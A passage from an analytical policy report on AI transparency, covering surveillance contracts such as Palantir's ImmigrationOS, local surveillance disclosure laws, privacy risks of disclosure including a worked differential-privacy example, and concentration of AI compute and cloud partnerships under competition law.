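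Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and listed five follow-up steps, including stricter reviews before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The company will also look again at how it manages staff with foreign security clearances, a change highlighted in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The Decoder objected that nobody had examined the data and that the summary didn't mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. None of the five steps commits Microsoft to publishing anything about its government customers.

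### Palantir and ImmigrationOS

The public could learn the main facts about ImmigrationOS from public documents, without a leak. On 11 April 2025, ICE awarded Palantir $30 million to build the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from procurement filings that it would help ICE select and apprehend people, spend less time and money on deportations, and track in "near real-time" who was leaving voluntarily. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) cites a public document in which ICE justified the lack of competitive bidding by calling the need "urgent and compelling" and Palantir the "only source" that could deliver in time.

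Someone watching only for new contracts could have missed all this, because the award modified an old one. The only practical way to follow the changes is to use the contract's number, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) gives. According to a *Wired* article reposted by Wancore, the contract began in 2022 at about $17 million, and ICE had already increased it five times, once by $19 million. *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*, from ExecutiveGov, reported that ICE made a further award for continued support on 25 September. The notice reproduced by HigherGov again named Palantir as the only possible source.

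The procurement documents are much less clear about data. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* quotes ICE's explanation that Palantir was already processing data from ICE, its parent department and "external sources", which ICE doesn't name there. The reposted *Wired* article describes records of people's eye colour, scars and tattoos, and of car journeys captured by licence-plate readers. But it relied on a government privacy assessment from 2016, so it didn't show what ICE had added since. An immigrant's lawyer could use an up-to-date assessment listing every source to find the origin of a mistake.

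Other links are unproven. *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) reports a record of Palantir's work for another federal agency that works with ICE, but a contract alone doesn't show whether the two agencies' systems share data. Palantir's use of Amazon's cloud doesn't prove that ImmigrationOS runs there either. The customer statements proposed for Microsoft could settle whether it does if they also covered contractors working for governments.

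ICE renewed the work despite the disclosure. Microsoft's terms of service banned mass surveillance of civilians, so evidence of it gave the company grounds to act. The ImmigrationOS documents, by contrast, described what ICE openly intended to do and what Palantir had agreed to build. Opponents learned what to campaign against, but they couldn't use the documents to show that anyone had broken a promise.

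### From research papers to patents

Some surveillance systems start with published research. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at a leading conference on computer vision (teaching computers to interpret images) and the patents that cite them. The sample included more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans.

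Microsoft produced more of this work than any other institution, according to Birhane's university, Trinity College Dublin. The United States and China led among countries. Papers often called people "objects", so someone searching for surveillance research could easily miss those papers.

These figures need careful reading because a count of papers also rises when a field publishes more, and extracting data about people isn't always surveillance. A driverless car, for example, has to detect pedestrians. A patent shows what its owner might build, but not whether anyone has built or sold it. A reader tracing an idea from a paper to a police car would also need the product's name and the contract. Papers and patents in this field are already public, so publishing contracts and deployments would add more than further disclosure about research.

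### Laws that make police disclose

New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the city's police to publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology. An inspector general audits these policies each year. The first audit found that the police had "largely complied" but needed to be clearer about what they were doing, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*.

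The police can also avoid writing a new policy by stretching an old one to cover new technology. New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) covered five technologies introduced in 2023, including Digidog, a remotely operated four-legged robot. City & State New York (2024) reported that the police had put the robot under their existing policy for "situational awareness cameras". The inspector general allowed such grouping for substantially similar tools but thought Digidog needed its own policy. *NYPD’s eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy* (Pozarycki, 2024) describes a further report, from that December, which found that the police drone programme had also broken the disclosure rules.

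San Francisco's 2019 law is stronger as written because the elected Board of Supervisors has to approve each policy. City departments had until December 2019 to propose policies for the technologies they already used, but the board didn't adopt its first until July 2021. The San Francisco Controller's Office report *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found 53 policies in place by August 2024, but 31 technologies that predated the law still had none, and 22 of those belonged to the police. No office was responsible for checking compliance.

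Voters then loosened the rules for the police. Under Proposition E, passed in March 2024, officers can use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before proposing a policy, and can keep using it for as long as approval takes. The measure also exempted police cameras in public places and drones in vehicle chases. The auditors recommend copying San Jose, where only high-risk uses need the city council's approval. That would save time on minor tools, but the police department still hasn't filed 22 policies, and a deadline with a penalty may do more to fix that than a simpler process.

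Local laws also seem to have stopped surveillance in some cases. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* describes two in Massachusetts. Police in Somerville withdrew requests for licence-plate readers and video-analysis software after councillors objected, and in Cambridge the prospect of a law ended a planned partnership with Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring. The group campaigns against mass surveillance, so it has a reason to choose successes. Both examples depended on the councillors' power to refuse, which New York's law doesn't provide. A Lawfare review of 14 local laws judged them promising but warned that companies still hide their products by making police sign nondisclosure agreements.

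### Systems the registers leave out

Public registers omit many of the most powerful surveillance systems. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Police, migration and border agencies will have to register their high-risk systems, but in a section that only officials can read. The American federal inventory of AI uses excludes intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list individual uses. San Francisco exempts its sheriff and district attorney where disclosure would obstruct an investigation or prosecution.

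Governments give legal reasons for some of these gaps. EU countries keep control of their own national security, and California treats sheriffs and district attorneys as county officers whom a city can't fully regulate. There is also a practical reason, which is that suspects who know how a system works may avoid it. This is a persuasive reason to keep a watch list or a hidden camera's position secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a system's existence, supplier, price and error rate. ICE published the existence, supplier and price of ImmigrationOS and did not abandon the project.

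*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from first idea to current use, including American licence-plate readers, British facial recognition vans, the Israeli army's Lavender and Amsterdam's welfare model. Centralised systems, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many organisations that it was hard to hold any of them to account. The study was limited to systems with enough public documentation in English, so its findings may not apply to the best-hidden ones.

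A government that won't publish an entry could still give it to a judge or inspector with security clearance, and publish the number of entries it withholds. If that number rose from 20 to 200 in a year, legislators would know to ask why.

### Checks that collect data about people

Several ways of checking on AI companies would also gather information about their customers. The table gives four.

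| Measure | What it collects | Who sees it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Cloud company; government on request | US rule for foreign customers proposed in January 2024, not final by the end of 2025 |
| Location checks on chips | Chip's identity and approximate position | Chip seller; export officials | US bill introduced in May 2025, not passed by the end of that year |
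| Retained chat logs | Users' questions and the answers | Developer; opposing lawyers if a court orders it | EU law limits retention to what a stated purpose needs; US courts can order more |
| Searchable training datasets | Names, faces and captions copied from the web | Anyone, if the search is public | EU privacy law covers personal data even when it is online; California's excludes much of what people made public |

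Under the American cloud proposal, companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. They would have to ask every customer for some information to find out which ones are foreign, though a size threshold could exempt most people. At 30% of its peak speed, an H100 would need about 47 million hours to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than 5,000 years for someone renting a single chip. Even a threshold a thousandth as large would exempt nearly all individuals. Companies would still have to watch for large customers who split their orders between accounts. Identity checks wouldn't have revealed Unit 8200's project, because Microsoft knew who the customer was but not what was in the files.

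The Chip Security Act is a bill that aims to catch chip smuggling. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server at a known location and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to show that a chip isn't in a banned country without revealing which building it is in. The check would give officials information about an individual if they used it on a graphics card in someone's home rather than on chips in a company's data centre.

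Demands for openness can harm bystanders, as happened with ChatGPT's chat logs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for users. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would normally have deleted, including many that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September, but the court later made it hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names protects users only to a limited extent, because people often describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in their conversations.

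A search tool for training data could help an illustrator find her drawings, but a stalker could also upload her photograph to find other pictures of her. In 2022 an artist searching LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web images, found photographs from her medical file. A tool that only checks whether one exact image is in the data would reveal less than one that searches for similar faces. Limiting queries to the person concerned would also help, but the developer would then have to collect proof of identity.

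### How a usage table can identify someone

Published statistics can expose people without naming anyone. Suppose a chatbot developer publishes how many users in a small county asked about addiction treatment, broken down by occupation. The figures below are invented.

| Occupation | Users | Asked about treatment | Small numbers hidden | A second number hidden | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
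| Teachers | 240 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Nurses | 180 | 11 | 11 | Hidden | 8 |
| Vets | 3 | 3 | Hidden | Hidden | 1 |
| Total | 423 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 25 |

All three vets asked about treatment, so anyone who knows that a local vet uses the chatbot can learn something very private about her from the first two columns of figures.

The simplest protection is suppression, which means hiding every number below a limit, here ten. But a reader can recover the vets' number from the total:

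28 − 14 − 11 = 3

The developer has to hide a second number and the matching user counts. A reader then knows only that nurses and vets together account for 14 of the 28. This protects the vets, but a health officer planning support for nurses loses a figure she could have used.

Differential privacy takes another approach and adds a random number to each count. The developer chooses a setting, called epsilon, that controls how much any one person can affect the published result, and lower values give more protection. With the usual kind of noise and an epsilon of 0.5, 95% of the random numbers fall within this range:

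± (1 ÷ 0.5) × ln 20 ≈ ± 6

Whether a particular vet asked about treatment then changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose a neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that she had asked, and knew nothing linking her behaviour to the other vets'. Seeing the table could raise his estimate to about 15% at most. If he assumes that the three vets behave alike, the protection is weaker, because the count could differ by three depending on whether they all asked.

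An error of six makes a count of 14 nearly useless but hardly matters in a national count of 14,000. Repeated publication makes the trade-off worse, because someone could average 12 monthly tables and cut the typical error on a steady count to less than one person. To protect a whole year of tables as well as a single one, the developer would need to add 12 times as much noise to each month's table, or about ±72. The national figure would still be accurate to about half a per cent, but the county figure would be useless. The US Census Bureau faced this problem when it used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and Alabama sued over the accuracy of local counts.

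### Institutions in detail, people in aggregate

The vets' table and the cloud contracts both support requiring detailed disclosure about institutions but only aggregates about individuals. The public can learn how officials use their power from a ministry's storage total, which reveals little about anyone's private life. The public doesn't need to see a vet's question to a chatbot, which would reveal a great deal about her. Aggregates should cover groups large enough that the noise is small relative to the count.

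The rule is hard to apply to very small institutions. A cloud customer registered as a company may in practice be one exiled journalist, and naming her could put her in danger. A customer list should therefore cover only government bodies, their contractors and very large buyers. The rule can also hide too much about officials, since the person who approved a surveillance contract is an individual, but the public has good reason to see that decision.

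People also need to see their own records, as the benefits claimant did. If ImmigrationOS wrongly lists an immigrant as overstaying a visa, a national error rate won't help that person correct the mistake.

Aggregate statistics can harm a group even when they identify nobody in it. Suppose a developer published how often people in each district asked about immigration law. A count of 5,000 would exceed any minimum set for publication, and ICE could use it to decide where to send officers. Suppressing small counts or adding noise wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the accurate total. The developer should publish only a national figure for a topic like that.

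## Disclosure and market concentration

A few cloud companies rent computing power to most AI developers, including some they compete with, and outsiders know little about these deals. Disclosure could help new firms enter this market, but it could also let the biggest companies see what their rivals are doing.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gave a lower figure of about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The difference probably comes from a mistake that it corrected in April. According to the changelog from Epoch AI (2026), it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the total for "other" owners, so it counted them twice. This inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The five companies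 own about 14.25 million, so the two calculations are roughly:

Before the correction: 14.25 ÷ 21 ≈ 68%

After the correction: 14.25 ÷ 20 ≈ 71%

None of the five publishes a full count of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the totals from sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, tells investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies, then compares the results with each company's capital spending. Meta's spending rose so fast in 2025 that its estimated 11% share of Nvidia's data centre revenue looked too low, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13%. Epoch AI then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

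These are cumulative sales, so they include chips that nobody had installed yet. Epoch AI also defines ownership informally, attributing a data centre's chips to the technology company that controls them, even if outside investors paid for some.

### A simple concentration index

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. The table uses Epoch's estimates as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

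| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 | Cloud customers, Google DeepMind, search and adverts |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 | Cloud customers, including Anthropic |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 | Its own AI lab; choosing posts and adverts |
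| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |
| Everyone else | 5.75 million | 28.75% | Up to about 120 | Smaller clouds, Chinese companies, xAI, research laboratories |

The next largest owner is probably CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI and has about 850,000 H100-equivalents. The index would be about 1,240 if all the remaining owners were tiny, and about 1,360 if they were all CoreWeave's size. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated.

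But a start-up can't rent from every owner. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch made these estimates, and without Meta's chips the index rises to between about 1,410 and 1,570. The index also treats Microsoft and OpenAI as unconnected companies, although Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI.

The shares are different when counted by the companies that use the chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and xAI about 0.6 million. Together with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running by then. The leaders' share may grow quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world total tripled, so its share grew by a third. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a 20% share and it grew at that rate each year, it would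 reach 40% in about two and a half years.

An owner can also rent to a direct competitor. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Those chips would appear under xAI in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users. An authority needs both tables, and it also needs the contract to see which company could cut off the other.

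### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used its section 6(b) power, which lets it demand answers from companies without accusing them of anything. Press reports and company statements put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, added many of the partnerships' terms to what was already public.

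| Subject | What the public knew | What the documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google | More than one company seemed to see its investment and the cloud spending as linked, although one had publicly called them separate |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | At least one developer couldn't launch a model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it |
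| Business secrets | Microsoft had held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board | One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends |
| Access to chips | Developers had waited months for chips in late 2023 | One cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" |

The launch restriction was part of a "parity" clause, which also barred the developer from reserving a substantially better model for its direct customers. Customers therefore had less reason to leave the partner's cloud, and a business choosing a supplier would have wanted to know that.

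FTC staff called the spending arrangement "circular". Suppose a cloud company invests $8 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $6 billion of it on the investor's cloud. The cloud company gets the $6 billion back as revenue and keeps its stake in the developer. To win that business, a rival cloud would have to offer lower prices and perhaps a multibillion-dollar investment too. An outsider who saw only the $6 billion in sales could also overestimate independent demand.

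The cloud partners gained information that could help them compete with the developers they had funded. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another developer that knew of this plan could negotiate a ban on such training when choosing a cloud partner.

The published report is much less precise than the documents behind it because FTC staff had to protect trade secrets. They often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it, and they blacked out many numbers. They made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by one other commissioner, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) and became the agency's chairman three days later.

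The report also soon became outdated. It used company documents from no later than September 2024, and OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon. A developer negotiating with a cloud company today needs current terms. A better rule would require both partners to publish a short summary within 30 days of signing, covering the investment's size, any minimum spending, any exclusive or parity terms, and the end date. They could keep their prices and technical plans confidential.

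The same rule could cover exclusive data licences. On the EU's training data form, developers state whether they have licensed data, but not whether the seller has agreed to license it to no one else. Reddit's February 2024 filing for its stock market listing disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. A new developer would learn from such a filing roughly what a large collection of human conversation costs. It would also need to know whether the licences were exclusive to tell whether it could buy the same data.

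### The British and European cloud investigations

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating the cloud market in October 2023. According to its page *Cloud services market investigation*, its final decision in July 2025 recommended prioritizing investigations of Microsoft and Amazon that could have led to binding rules for each. The CMA's board decided against this on 31 March 2026. It instead accepted non-binding promises from both companies about making their services work with others and about egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.

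In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes calls the decision a surprise and expects people to ask whether the CMA is underusing its powers. The CMA did decide to investigate Microsoft's business software, whose licences may restrict competition in the cloud. That investigation was due to start in May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. The CMA had earlier closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

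The European Commission went further on 8 December 2026, when it designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission opened its investigations in November 2025 and told both companies its preliminary view the following June.

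*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that Amazon and Microsoft now have six months to make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered on their clouds. If they don't comply, they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A third investigation, into whether the law suits cloud computing, is still open. These rules could help an AI developer that wants to leave Amazon or Microsoft, but data portability won't release it from a promise to spend $4 billion.

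### Building on securities law

Publicly traded American companies already have to tell investors about important risks and events, in annual and quarterly reports and in prompt notices of major developments. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a research group called the AI Disclosures Project, argue in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025) that AI disclosure should start from this system. They think competition for profit and market share causes the AI risks that companies most need to disclose.

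They propose four changes. Large private companies that raise money from hundreds of shareholders would have to report much as public companies do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, would define which AI incidents are "material", or important enough to matter to an investor. Companies would report those incidents promptly and describe each year how much they depend on particular suppliers of models, chips and cloud services. The SEC would also prosecute companies that lie about AI.

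CoreWeave shows how much such filings can reveal. While preparing to list its shares in 2025, the company disclosed that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity. It then updated the power figure every quarter. Epoch can therefore estimate that CoreWeave had between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a range of about 7%. For Google DeepMind's compute, the top of Epoch's range is about two and a half times the bottom. The filings clearly help, though CoreWeave is also easier to measure because it does little except AI.

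For competition, the most useful part of the proposal is the annual account of suppliers. A developer would have to disclose if one cloud company provided most of its compute and could terminate the contract. The weakness is that companies would have to disclose only what is material to their investors. A $3 billion spending promise is vital to a young developer but may be too small for Google to have to report. Investors also have no reason to object to market power that raises their returns, so a filing could satisfy them and still omit what a rival or a regulator needs. Listing the partnership terms that companies must disclose would therefore be safer than leaving the choice to their lawyers.

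### Compliance costs

Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks disclosure rules could increase concentration. He points out in *AI Model Facts* that companies spend heavily on getting every answer right because they can face penalties for mistakes. A large company may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none. If states adopt different rules, the start-up has to follow them all. Perault's firm invests in start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules, but fixed costs do take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A disclosure that cost $200,000 a year to prepare would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $5 million and a negligible share of Google's.

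Perault proposes a short fact sheet instead, published only by developers of base models, which other firms build on. It would give the model's release date, knowledge cutoff and supported languages, the company's location, a link to its terms of service and perhaps some standard test scores. The sheet would be cheap to produce and useful to customers choosing between models. But it wouldn't include compute, data sources or cloud contracts, so it would be of little use to an author or a competition authority.

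Much of Perault's objection does not apply to laws with size thresholds. A model large enough to fall under California's SB 53 would probably cost hundreds of millions of euros to train, going by the European Commission's cost estimate for smaller runs. A developer that can pay for that can also afford legal advice, and the law's heavier duties apply only to companies with high revenues. Perault has a better case against California's training data law, AB 2013, which has no size threshold and also applies to firms that substantially modify someone else's model.

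The burden of disclosure also depends on what a rule requires. The proposed federal energy survey would take each respondent about nine hours a year. The small Apertus team had kept good records, and its training data summary was rated higher than OpenAI's. A start-up can report its chip-hours from an invoice, but forecasting every harm its model might cause would take much longer and expose it to more legal risk. Small firms are also customers, and a start-up that builds on another company's model would benefit from knowing that the developer is bound to one cloud provider.

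### Easier coordination between sellers

Published information can also help a few big sellers keep prices high. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Sellers had negotiated confidential discounts with each customer, and the authority wanted to encourage price competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year.

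They concluded that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity had much influence on the rise. A better explanation was that prices had stayed lower because firms could win customers with discounts their rivals didn't know about. Once the authority published the prices, rivals could see a discount and match it, so offering one no longer won much business.

Cloud companies also negotiate discounts privately, and the FTC found that some AI partners got much bigger ones than certain advertised rates. Suppose that a start-up rents 1,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour. A price rise like Denmark's would add 30 to 40 cents an hour:

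1,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.30 to $0.40 ≈ $2.6 million to $3.5 million

The comparison with concrete is imperfect, because cloud services differ more from each other and sellers that are tripling their capacity every year have strong reasons to compete for customers. But the concrete study is still a good reason not to publish what each customer pays. Publishing plans for new data centres carries a similar risk, because a company that sees its rivals limiting construction can safely do the same. Towns need to know about such plans before a vote, so the benefit of disclosing individual sites seems to justify the risk. Requiring every cloud company to publish its worldwide building plans for the next five years would be harder to justify.

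American authorities once told hospitals that they could safely take part in price surveys if an outsider ran the survey and the data was more than three months old. Each statistic also had to draw on at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of the data. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because software can now extract more from old and aggregated data. Even the old standard would be hard to meet in the cloud market, which has so few large sellers. A regulator could collect individual prices in confidence and publish a broad average if enough smaller cloud companies contributed to hide the large companies' prices.

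None of this is a strong objection to publishing past training compute, water use or the existence of an exclusive contract, because a cloud company can't tell from those facts whether a rival has just offered a customer a discount.

### Lists of data that only rich firms can buy

Publishing a detailed list of a model's training data could raise the price of that data. Once a website's owner learns that a leading model relied on its pages, the owner can block crawlers and ask for payment. An established developer can afford to pay and may already have a copy from before the block, while a new developer has neither advantage. If 100 important sources each charged $5 million a year, the total would be $500 million, more than most start-ups could pay. A rich company could also use a rival's list to find good sources and sign exclusive deals with them.

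Higher prices for training data aren't necessarily a failure of disclosure, because websites and authors may be entitled to the money. Exclusive licences are a bigger problem for competition, and secrecy makes them harder to detect. A public list of training data would save newcomers more work than it would save large developers, which can already pay people to find valuable data. Legislators could keep the list public and restrict exclusive licences held by the largest developers. Groups of rights holders, such as data trusts, could also offer the same published rates to everyone.

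### How disclosure makes entry easier

A new developer has to persuade investors that it can build a competitive model on a given budget, and open projects make this much easier. The main training run for Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. An entrant could base its cost estimate on that figure, read how the team prepared its data, and avoid repeating some of the team's mistakes.

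For GPT-6 Astra, an entrant has only Epoch's estimate of training compute, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s running at 30% of their peak, that would take about 440 million chip-hours and cost about $880 million at $2 per chip-hour. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so the true cost could be anywhere from about $29 million to $26 billion, which is too wide a range for investors to plan with. If OpenAI published the real figure, which it knows, entrants could judge whether they had any chance of matching the model.

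Knowing the methods would help entrants more than knowing the cost, and AI 2040 argues that shared research would make it harder for one company to pull ahead. But publishing efficient methods would also make them available to people who might misuse them, so the case for publishing costs is stronger. Cost disclosure seems likely to help entrants more than incumbents, as long as small firms are exempt from the heavier duties and customers' prices stay confidential. This judgement rests on partial evidence, because nobody has measured how an AI disclosure law affects entry.

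### Openness without control of compute

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that publishing a model's weights or code does not reduce market concentration. Building a large model and running it for many users takes computing power, data and skilled labour, and a few companies control most of these. By the same reasoning, an entrant that knew exactly how OpenAI had trained Astra would still need the chips. The paper accepts that open models have real benefits, since outsiders can examine, reuse and adapt them.

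They also argue that openness can strengthen large companies. Most developers use software tools such as PyTorch, which Meta created, and TensorFlow, which Google created. When outsiders improve an open model built with these tools, the company that created the tools can easily add the improvements to its own products. A company can also cite its open releases to argue for lighter regulation. Even EleutherAI's Pythia models, which came with their data and code, are of little commercial use to someone who can't pay to run them.

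This is a persuasive argument that disclosure won't break up the market by itself, but a weaker one that openness makes no difference to competition. A business that has downloaded a model can move it to another cloud provider if its current one raises prices. Apertus also shows that a team outside the big companies can build a large model when a public institution provides the computing power.

Regulators therefore need powers to change who gets compute and on what terms, as well as disclosure. If a published summary reveals a parity clause, a regulator must be able to strike it down. Access rules could also stop a dominant cloud company from using a customer's confidential data to build a competing model or from favouring its own AI lab when chips are scarce.

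Merger control has to cover deals that aren't formally takeovers. An FTC study counted 616 transactions over about a decade that five large technology companies didn't have to report in advance. More recently, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have each hired the leaders of an AI start-up and licensed its technology without buying the company. Authorities could require companies to report such deals, and any large investment in which the recipient promises to buy the investor's services, before it is too late to block them.

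Public compute would give developers another supplier, though it would have to be enormous to change the ownership figures. Adding a million H100-equivalents would take about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost $12–16 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 each, not counting buildings and power. The five companies' share would fall only from 71% to 68%. But over a year those chips could supply enough computing time for more than 1,400 training runs the size of Apertus's.
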